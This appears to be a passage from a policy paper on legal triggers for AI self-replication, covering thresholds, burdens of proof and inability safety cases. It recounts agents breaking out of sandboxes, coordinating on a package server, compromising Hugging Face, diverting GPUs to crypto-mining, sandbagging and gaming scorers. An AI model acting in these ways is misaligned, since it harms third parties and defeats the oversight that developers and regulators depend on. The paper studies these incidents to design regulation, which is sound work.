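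Much weaker models could cross the threshold if nobody notices their failures. At an hour per try, the ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite would allow 240 tries. A model that succeeded once in 200 tries would then have a reproduction number of 1.2. It would also need 240 reachable targets, which would be hard to find while few exposed machines have GPUs.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express the critical success rate as the share of agents lost in each round divided by the number of new agents that a success adds for each existing one. If a population loses 1% of its agents per round and a success adds one agent for each existing one, any success rate above 1% produces growth.

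Crawley and Tanaka mainly worry that agents may succeed more often in larger groups. In their worked case, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and measures a 10% success rate, below the 20% needed for the group to grow. If each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 2.4%, as they assume, a group of more than about 463 would grow. They invented the 2.4% for what they call a toy theory, so 463 is not an estimate for real systems. But they point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. A test report should therefore state how many agents were tested together.

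A reproduction number below one doesn't guarantee safety if new copies keep escaping. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that unauthorised copies can increase without limit, even though each line dies out, if a growing authorised population keeps producing them. With a reproduction number of 0.8 and a steady 100 escapes per generation, the unauthorised population would level off at 500 running copies, but it would keep growing if the number of escapes did. The paper also shows that two populations that would each die out alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce, so testing models separately may miss a risk.

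Testers can easily mismeasure how many new copies each copy makes. If they average over a finished run, the result is always just below one, because every copy except the original has exactly one parent. The worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or slightly less than one new copy per copy, counting the original, but this does not mean it was dying out. Testers need to measure the early generations, before the network runs out of machines.

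### Choosing the threshold

A probability in a statute means little without a time period. A 20% chance per month becomes a 93% chance over a year if the months are independent. The number of agents matters in the same way. If each agent has a 1% chance, a hundred independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The rule also has to specify what a success must produce. One copy that lasts a month may be enough to trigger a containment duty, while a rule about uncontrolled spread should use the reproduction number.

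Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it can help add more members, and they count a controller and its internal subagents as one member. This way of counting is right for the reproduction number, but the legal definition of a copy should also include copies that cannot reproduce.

A usable clause might cover a model if ten agents, each with $1,000 and 30 days, would have at least a 20% chance of leaving a copy that goes on to meet the persistence minimum. The calculation should assume the agents try to leave such a copy, because the trigger concerns ability, not propensity.

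The 20% threshold also needs a justification. A duty is worth imposing when the chance of an escape, multiplied by the harm the duty would prevent, exceeds its cost. If security costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, the break-even chance is 2%. The laboratory threshold could be higher because test targets are usually easier than real ones. A 20% success rate in the laboratory would correspond to a 2% chance of escape in the real world if real conditions cut the success rate tenfold, but nobody has measured that factor.

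This uncertainty is a good reason to put the method in the statute and let a regulator set and revise the figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. If a legislature fixed the figure now, it would probably stay in law after the test it was based on had fallen out of use.

### A margin for progress between tests

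If developers test every six months, a model just below the threshold today may have a successor well above it before the next test, because small improvements add up across stages. Halving Model A's failure rate at every stage would raise its chance of finishing from 22% to 51%.

The regulator can use past progress to set a lower warning line. Odds, the number of successes per failure, are easier to extrapolate than percentages near 0% and 100%. The UK AI Security Institute's replication scores rose from about 5% to 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025, so the odds doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, a warning six months before a legal threshold of 20% would come at about 11%. In Palisade's test, Claude went from 6% to 81% in nine months. That multiplies the odds by about 17 every six months and puts the warning line at about 1.4%.

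The two results measure different things, and the Claude figure compares only two models on one test. Even so, the gap is too wide for a fixed margin to be safe. Testing every major model before release, including release for internal use, reduces the need for a margin but does not remove it, because people can improve a released model with a better scaffold or more training.

Forecasts could help to set the margin. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods of predicting agents' scores from inputs such as training computation and release date. A regulator should backtest any forecast of replication scores before using it to relax a test schedule.

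### Ordinary skills as warning signs

Customers pay agents to rent servers, install software and keep programs running. The UK AI Security Institute describes the capabilities that automate valuable work as "inherently dual-use", since they may also help malicious users. Developers can fairly object that a rule based on precursor skills would cover every capable agent. An any-stage rule would have this effect, and firms would have to pay for containment because their product was good at system administration.

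One argument for counting partial success is that a regulator who waits for full success may have no time left to act. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds for replication, then less than a year after a closed model first fully succeeds, anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same.

Both sides have a point, and a rule can accommodate both by covering models that lack only one stage. For this one-gap estimate, testers count the model's weakest stage as passed and multiply its success rates on the other stages. Model A scores 43% and Model B scores 100%. A model that is excellent at installing software but weak at everything else still scores low.

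Palisade's results suggest this would have given a useful warning. Claude Opus 4.5 fell below a 20% threshold on the whole task, but installing the copy was its only weak stage, so its one-gap estimate was 86%. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed the threshold easily three months later. The estimate for the earlier Opus 4 was only 25%, so a warning line at 50% would have flagged Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.

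The evidence comes from one family of models on one test with weak targets, and a rule is easy to fit to results already known. The same threshold would have flagged Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 64%, although it completed the task in only 19% of runs. Many ordinary coding agents would probably cross the threshold too. The one-gap estimate is therefore a reasonable basis for more frequent testing, but a poor one for restricting a product.

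### One line or several

A single threshold is easy to administer and makes developers' obligations clear. But small measurement errors can have large consequences. With a 20% threshold, a few lucky runs could raise a model's score from 19% to 21% and take its developer from having no obligations to having all of them. Developers will most strongly dispute results near the threshold, and regulators may set it too high because the consequences of crossing it are so heavy.

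Graded duties make a mistake less serious. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a model bill with several levels of risk. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary on the bill, the medium level covers systems with "a small chance" of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. Their developers would have to test them every month, and stop training and report if a system reached 80% on any listed benchmark. Systems at the next level would need permits.

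Early testing with light duties is sensible, but a threshold of 80% on any one benchmark is an any-stage rule. If the benchmarks were the four stages of replication, work on Model A would have to stop because the model is good at getting weights. Work on a model that scored 79% on every stage could continue, although that model would have a 39% chance of completing all four, nearly twice Model A's.

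Levels also have to follow what matters for control. Raizada and colleagues offer a ready-made scale, with six levels each for replication and persistence. Their persistence scale ranks how deeply a program embeds itself in a machine, so an agent that simply pays its rent on time would rank low even if nobody could stop it. A scale for legal duties could instead use the measures above, with figures that a regulator would adjust:

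| Finding under standard test conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| One-gap estimate above 50% | Tell the regulator and test more often |
| At least a 20% chance of leaving a lasting copy | Containment and reporting duties |
| Reproduction number above one | Strictest containment, with no public release of the weights |

More levels mean more results to dispute, and a new regulator could probably manage no more than three. The regulator should also be able to move a model to a lower level. If defenders cut the typical detection time from ten days to one, the model that succeeds once in 200 tries would get 24 tries instead of 240. Its reproduction number would fall from 1.2 to 0.12 without any change to the model.

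## Deciding who must prove what

Suppose a law applies to models whose success rate at replicating is at least 20%, and a model replicates in two trials out of ten. It is unclear whether the law applies, because the model's true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. The rules on proof decide which side loses in such a case.

### Producing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the duty to produce evidence must supply material such as test results. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is how sure the judge or official must be before treating something as proved. Civil courts mostly require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. American courts sometimes use a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence".

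The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. A developer has the model, the computers and the staff who know how to get the most out of it, so it makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence even if a regulator has to do the persuading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A law that did only this would require developers to produce evidence but would not require anyone to prove anything.

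The standard of proof matters as much as the duties do. If the legal threshold is a 20% success rate, a model might be tested against it in ten trials. Assuming every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, two successes would mean a 62% chance that the model's true rate exceeds the threshold, and no successes would still leave a 9% chance.

| Standard of proof | Regulator can prove the model is over the line | Developer can prove it is under | Neither can |
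|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 2 or more successes | 0 or 1 | No result |
| Clear and convincing, taken as 75% | 3 or more | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 95% | 5 or more | No result | 0 to 4 |

Courts do not attach exact figures to these standards, so the 75% is only an illustration, and the 95% is a scientific convention. At the lowest standard, every result settles the question, so it hardly matters which side has the burden of persuasion. At 95%, ten trials are never enough to clear a model, and the side with that burden loses at every result from zero to four.

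A "more likely than not" standard of proof seems right for duties that are tolerable even when the test is wrong, such as extra security. A regulator that wants to prohibit a model or prosecute somebody should have to meet a higher standard.

### California's exemption for harmless models

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on very large models, at first let developers decide for themselves whether they were exempt from most of its duties. Under the April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer was exempt if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to include a safety margin and account for capabilities that others could add later through further training or new tools. The hazardous capabilities included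 helping to make mass-casualty weapons and causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or autonomous crime. The list did not include self-replication, but the same structure would work for a replication rule.

A developer could claim the exemption before training if, for instance, the new model would be weaker on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities, and no more capable in general. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, but it did not have to wait for the new state regulator to agree. It could also claim the exemption after training, based on tests. A developer that claimed the exemption before training by honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had taken the usual precautions.

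The test was strict, but the developer did not have to convince anyone outside the company. The threat of perjury would deter a developer from lying, but would not stop it from running a weak test and sincerely believing the result.

By June the bill called this the "limited duty exemption" and asked for "reasonable assurance" instead of a reasonable exclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed abolishing the exemption, and gave two reasons in *SB 1047* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "perpetual catch-22", because developers had to assess a model before training it but could not test it until it existed. The committee also thought that a bill based on the idea that models above a certain size are risky should not exempt some of them completely.

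The Chamber overstated its case. Under the April text, a developer that could not claim the exemption was still allowed to train the model if it took precautions, including strong security and the ability to shut the model down, and no unreasonable risk remained. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption. The committee's objection is stronger, but it only shows that the exemption removed too many duties. The law could exempt a developer with good evidence of inability from the expensive duties and still require it to report incidents.

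The committee also closed a loophole for copies. The June text exempted "derivative" models from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. Under a replication statute, anything proved about a model should also apply to its unmodified copies, while a modified copy should require new evidence.

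The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had no exemption. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, assess each model before release, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the state disagreed with a developer's judgement, the Attorney General could have sued but would have had to persuade a court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes him as agreeing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

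### A presumption in Europe and a licence in the MONITOR Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it crosses the 10^25 threshold, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the provider can submit arguments with the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", it rejects them and the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

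Below the threshold, the burden shifts from the provider to the Commission, which must justify designating a model under criteria listed in an annex to the Act. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

Proof that a model cannot replicate would not be enough to rebut the European presumption, because systemic risk has many other sources. A replication law therefore needs its own grounds for rebuttal. It also needs a better screening measure than training computation, which misses small models that can replicate. One option is to reverse California's benchmark comparison, so that the law presumes a model can replicate if it does better on general agent benchmarks than a model that has already done so. Another measure could be the one-gap estimate, which counts a model's weakest stage as passed.

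An American drafter has to be careful with the word "presume". In federal civil trials, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the duty to produce evidence, so the regulator still has to persuade the court once the developer has produced some. Article 52 shifts the duty to persuade as well, and a statute meant to do the same should say so explicitly. Shifting only the duty to produce evidence is probably fairer when the screening fact is a rough measure such as a benchmark score.

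Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than a presumption. Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

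The four texts differ most in what happens when nobody can prove anything:

| Text | Who has to persuade whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April draft | The developer has to satisfy itself | Precautions apply |
| SB 1047, final text | The Attorney General has to persuade a court | The developer can release the model |
| EU AI Act, above the threshold | The provider has to persuade the Commission | Systemic-risk duties apply, but sales can continue |
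| MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it | The developer has to persuade the regulator | The developer cannot release the model |

When a developer needs a licence, delay hurts the developer, so it has a strong incentive to produce good evidence, but officials have little reason to hurry. A rule that applies only from release also comes late for this danger, because a model can escape while its developer is using it internally.

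Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. An informal request gives a developer no standard of proof to meet or dispute. A licence can improve on that only if the statute specifies whether the developer must show that the model cannot replicate or that its safeguards would prevent replication.

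### Why inability is hard to prove

No number of failed trials proves that a model can't replicate, though failures do put a limit on how often it would succeed.

After ten trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 26%. At that rate, p, the chance of ten failures in a row is 5%, since (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. For larger tests without a success, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a developer needs about 300 such trials to bring it near 1%. One success among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the developer then needs 473 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1%.

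The clause suggested earlier covers a model if ten agents, each with $1,000 and 30 days, have at least a 20% chance of leaving a lasting copy. If the agents succeed or fail independently, the threshold is about a 2.2% chance per agent. To show that a model falls below it, a developer would need to run about 135 agents and see every one fail. The starting money alone would be $135,000. A large company can afford that, but a university group or a small open-weight developer may not be able to.

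The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials are independent. Three hundred attempts against one server provide little evidence about how the model would do against another. A developer that wants to claim a 1% limit in the real world has to vary the targets, the cloud providers and the wording of the task.

### What more trials cannot cover

A statistical limit applies only to the model, scaffold and tools that the testers used. If the testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, 3,000 failed attempts are no better evidence than 300, because every trial has the same defect. Even after sound testing, the limit can go out of date as new tools and services appear.

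Fine-tuning is harder to allow for because it can take so little data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training with OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples begin to change a model's behaviour. It put the examples at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a new ability, but it may be enough to stop the model refusing a request. The April draft of SB 1047 sensibly counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it.

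The model may also be sandbagging, or doing worse on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no sign of models sandbagging unprompted, although they can do so when told to. If every case were recognisable, this result would put the rate below about 0.1% of transcripts. But skilful sandbagging would look like honest failure in a transcript, so the review is good evidence only against clumsy sandbagging. Newer models may also be better at sandbagging.

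The same institute and its collaborators tested whether sandbagging can be detected. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from honest ones. Training a sandbagging model on even one correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

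A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, so it hardly matters whether the model was hiding something or just needed an example. In either case, the score after such training is a better measure of its capability. A developer that relies on a model's failure in a test should have to try this training first.

### An inability safety case

A developer that has to prove inability needs an argument as well as a set of scores. Engineers call such an argument a safety case: a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, broken into smaller claims with evidence for each. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities. They start from the ways harm could come about, choose test tasks that stand in for them, fix the test conditions and connect the results back to the claim.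 For replication, the argument might run like this:

1. For the next six months, this model, with any tools a customer could reasonably obtain, has less than a 2% chance of leaving a lasting copy in a month.
2. The developer has listed every plausible route to a copy, including rented servers, stolen computing power, free hosting and hired helpers.
3. Each route contains at least one step that the model cannot do.
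4. For each of those steps there is a test no harder than the real thing, and the model fails it.
5. The testers brought out the model's full ability, by fine-tuning as well as prompting, and checked for sandbagging.
6. The result leaves enough margin for the better tools and scaffolds that will appear within the six months.

A model must complete every stage to replicate, so a developer can argue that it cannot replicate by showing that it fails at one unavoidable stage, and can concentrate its trials there. But such an obstacle may not last long. In Palisade's test, Claude got past its one weak stage within three months.

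The second claim is probably the weakest, because nobody can show that a list of routes is complete. Højmark and colleagues found that agents solved tasks in ways their testers had not planned for, and an agent trying to escape has more freedom than an agent in a test. The fourth claim often fails because testers assume that a laboratory task is easier than the real one. It usually is, but a test that ends after two hours may be harder than a real attempt that can go on for a month.

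Doubts about the individual claims also add up. A regulator that is 95% sure of each of the six claims should be only about 74% sure that all six are true, if the claims are independent. That would satisfy "more likely than not" but fall just short of the 75% used above for "clear and convincing". A developer that claims to be much more confident than this should explain why.

A developer can easily show that a small model cannot replicate autonomously if the model cannot keep a server running. Showing this for the leading closed models of late 2026 looks close to hopeless. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it could hardly argue that the model would have to break into other machines and would fail.

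### Who runs the tests

Developers can test earliest and most thoroughly, since they alone can fine-tune a closed model before release. They also gain most from a low score, so self-testing is a poor way to meet a duty to persuade, though it can meet a duty to produce evidence. TechEquity, a campaign group that the California committee quotes, wants developers to carry the burden of proof and regulators to be able to hold them to it.

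Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of just paying the government to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Tests are missing for much of the subject, but the verifiers don't exist yet either. The Institute for Security and Technology lists a system of certified assessors among the things that will take years to build, but Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

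If a developer chooses and pays its own verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient, and the developer has a reason to look for a lenient one. The regulator can weaken both incentives by assigning the verifier and collecting the fee itself.

Government testers have no such customer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current federal bills, would place government testers inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. But Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, as too small to assess models systematically, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

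Developers, verifiers and government can divide the work, because checking a result takes fewer trials than producing it. Suppose a developer reports no successes in 300 trials when the true rate is 20%. Fourteen repeat trials by a government team would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. So the developer could run the long series, an assigned verifier could choose the tasks and supervise the elicitation, and a small government team could repeat a sample with tasks it keeps secret. The sample would catch a badly wrong result but not a slightly wrong one, which is tolerable if the legal duties near the threshold are light.

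### What remains once ability is presumed

If the law presumes that a model can replicate and does not let the developer rebut this, the developer can no longer avoid the duties by running a weak test of the model's abilities. This removes much of the incentive for bad testing. The dispute then shifts to whether the developer's safeguards would stop a capable model, and someone must still bear the burden of proof on that question.

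The developer should have to prove that its safeguards work, since it designed them and can change them. It would need to show that they cover every way the model could copy itself, that skilled people tried to defeat them and failed, and that someone would notice if they stopped working. Ten failed attempts to break out would still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 26% on the success rate, just as ten failed attempts to replicate would. The developer's own confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's networks.

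A developer can strengthen a case that rests on safeguards by adding more of them, but can't do the same for a case that rests on a model's inability. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time let through 1% of attempts if they fail independently. But the barriers may share a weakness, such as one administrator's password, and someone may switch them off after the inspection. Proof about safeguards therefore has to be renewed in a way that proof about a fixed set of weights does not.

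Even when the law presumes that a model can replicate, the developer should have to keep testing how capable it is, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. The presumption could cover both a model that succeeds one time in five against undefended servers and a model that can break into a bank, and the second needs much stronger safeguards.

None of this helps a developer that wants to publish its weights. Whoever downloads them can remove the safeguards, so the developer can only try to prove that the model is unable to replicate or acquire resources on its own. A presumption that no evidence could rebut would in practice ban open-weight release above the screening line. A legislature that wants such a ban should vote on it openly. Otherwise the statute should let developers rebut the presumption for open-weight models, but under a stricter standard than for closed ones,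 because they cannot take the files back if the proof turns out to be wrong.

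## Treating observed escape attempts as grounds for duties

A model can score low on a replication test and still try to escape. Suppose an agent has replicated in one of 100 test runs, well below a 20% threshold, and then tries during ordinary work to copy its weights to an outside server, but a firewall stops it. A capability trigger doesn't apply because the score is too low, and an event trigger doesn't apply because nothing got out. Legislators have to decide whether the attempt should create legal duties anyway.

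### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best-documented case began as a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test used two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared package server.

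Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on tasks like these found that they could leave each other messages on the package server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary with the same title.

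The agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed in public, and on 11 July they began running commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the processes that serve datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They also took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored material in a stranger's account at another service.

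Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after they had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, which set off an alert on 19 July.

The agents do not seem to have copied any weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions no copying, and Hyperdimensional's essay on the incident says the agents did not try. But METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and left out the extent of the compromise, so the only evidence about 19 July, when the agents controlled a cluster inside OpenAI, comes from OpenAI.

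### How the incident fits the definition

Under the five-element definition proposed earlier, the agents acquired resources but did not replicate:

| Element | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sets up another agent | No | OpenAI launched the agents, which then recruited others that were already running |
| The new agent has the same or derived weights, or the first agent's instructions and memory | No | One agent handed its research to a successor with a larger budget, but OpenAI had started both |
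| The new agent responds and can act | No | The software left on Hugging Face's servers only carried out commands |
| The new agent runs on a machine whose owner has not agreed, or its responsible person cannot stop it | No | The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could stop them |
| An agent gains the use of money, computing power or accounts without agreement | Yes | The agents used other people's accounts and servers, though apparently no money |

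The last row contradicts Hyperdimensional's statement that the agents did not look for other computing power. The agents used other people's machines to relay requests and launch further attacks, although they did not need other computing power to run their models.

Persistence is harder to judge. Individual agents stopped when their test runs ended, but their work outlasted them. A regulator looking only for a copied model would have found nothing to act on. OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, which wiped an earlier message board, and agents had a new one within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. CyberScoop quotes Hugging Face describing a control channel that moved itself between public services.

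### Other attempts, real and staged

OpenAI's investigation found earlier attempts by its agents. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to trick the package server into connecting it. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

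Other companies have seen similar behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's paper on an agent model called ROME, describes a case of resource acquisition. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and researchers traced it to times when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, though no one had prompted it to do either. Alibaba had supplied the chips for training, so the diversion counts as acquiring computing power without agreement, but not as replication. The paper treats the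 episode briefly, and outsiders would need the logs to rule out other explanations.

Before these cases, the evidence came mostly from staged experiments. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models a goal, let them discover that they were going to be replaced, and gave them what looked like a way to copy their weights. Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, copied dummy files that they took to be their own weights. Critics objected that the prompts invited this by telling the models to achieve their goal at all costs, although Apollo also saw some scheming, less often, without that instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compared such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. These objections are weaker against the 2026 cases, in which agents got into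 real systems that nobody had told them to enter.

### Four combinations of ability and attempt

| Test score | Attempt observed? | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Test the next model |
| Low | Yes | Keep the records, find the cause, restrict the tools involved and test again with more effort |
| High | No | The containment and reporting duties of a capability trigger |
| High | Yes | The same duties, and a halt to the activity until someone outside the team has reviewed the cause |

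Developers are most likely to dispute the second row. A failed attempt by a weak model hurts nobody, so they could fairly ask why it should create any duties for them. First, the attempt may show that the test was wrong, because a model that fails in the laboratory but gets past two real barriers at work is probably more able than its score suggests. Second, the cause often lies in the training, which the next model may share. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, because the training sometimes rewarded it. A stronger model trained in the same way would probably learn the same behavior. The duties in that row are therefore easy to meet and aimed at the cause.

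A model's propensity to escape depends heavily on how it is set up. This matters in the third row, where a developer might ask for lighter duties because its model has never tried to escape. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That result could justify lighter duties for the finished product, but it is a poor guide to how the same model would behave in a research cluster or once its weights were published.

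Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once, because the few that still make an attempt can influence the rest. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A developer that tests agents one at a time will miss this effect.

A model with no observed escape attempts may also be hiding them. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". She expects that within six months leading agents will be able to keep a covert operation running inside an AI company. If she is right, a trigger based on observed attempts will become less reliable as models improve, so it should supplement a capability trigger, not replace it.

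### What the law of attempt can offer

Criminal law punishes people who try to commit a crime and fail. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an intent to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American states, requires a "substantial step". Intent is so central that the requirement can be stricter for an attempt than for the completed crime. In England, a person who means only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but not of attempted murder if the victim lives.

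People disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything. A rule based on intent would also fail in practice because motives are hard to establish, even when investigators can read an agent's reasoning. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents did not mean to escape for good on either account, so a law against attempted escape that required such an intent would not have covered them.

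The agents often knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Such a statement would be damning evidence against a human defendant, but if a developer's duties depended on its model's written reasoning, the developer would have a reason to train the model to reason in more innocent terms. The reasoning would then no longer give useful warning of misconduct. OpenAI says that the monitors it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

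A rule based on conduct avoids both problems. It could count an attempt whenever an agent, without authorisation, takes a step that would do one of the following if it worked:

- get the agent past a control on where it can run or connect;
- move its weights, or its instructions and memory, outside the places where its owner keeps them;
- give it the use of somebody else's money, computers or accounts.

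AI law could usefully borrow criminal law's distinction between preparing and attempting. On 12 May, an OpenAI agent left a note on the package server asking others for a missing file. The note alone would be preparation at most, whereas the trick that another agent had tried four days earlier was an attempt. English law also convicts people for attempts that could never have succeeded, and a conduct rule should cover such attempts too, because an agent that copies dummy weights behaves the same way as one that copies real ones. The agents made an attempt of this kind in July, when they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer did not contain.

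The defense of abandonment fits less well. The Model Penal Code excuses a person who voluntarily gives up an attempt, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. But hundreds of agents run on the same weights, and one agent's refusal does not restrain the rest. Refusals help measure how prone a model is to attempt escape, but they should not excuse another agent's attempt.

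A conduct rule would catch many trivial incidents, since OpenAI's review alone covered millions of runs. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A statute could grade incidents by how far the agent got. The developer would log an attempt that stayed inside the sandbox, investigate one that reached the developer's other systems, and halt the activity after one that reached an outsider. Under such a statute, the use of strangers' Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, if noticed, would have required a halt more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Whether the developer must also report an attempt is a separate question.

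### Attempts that testers invite

Palisade told its agents to break into a server and copy themselves, so their success shows that they can do this but not whether they would try it without being told to. If such a result counted as an escape attempt, anyone who ran a serious replication test would take on legal duties. When a model escapes because a tester asked it to, the tester should only have to record a capability score.

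OpenAI's case is mixed. The test prompted the models to pursue advanced hacking, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse, but the agents' assigned targets were programs inside the test, not another company. Whether an action legally counts as an escape attempt should depend on how far the agent went beyond its instructions. By that measure, the intrusion was an attempt even though the testers had invited hacking.

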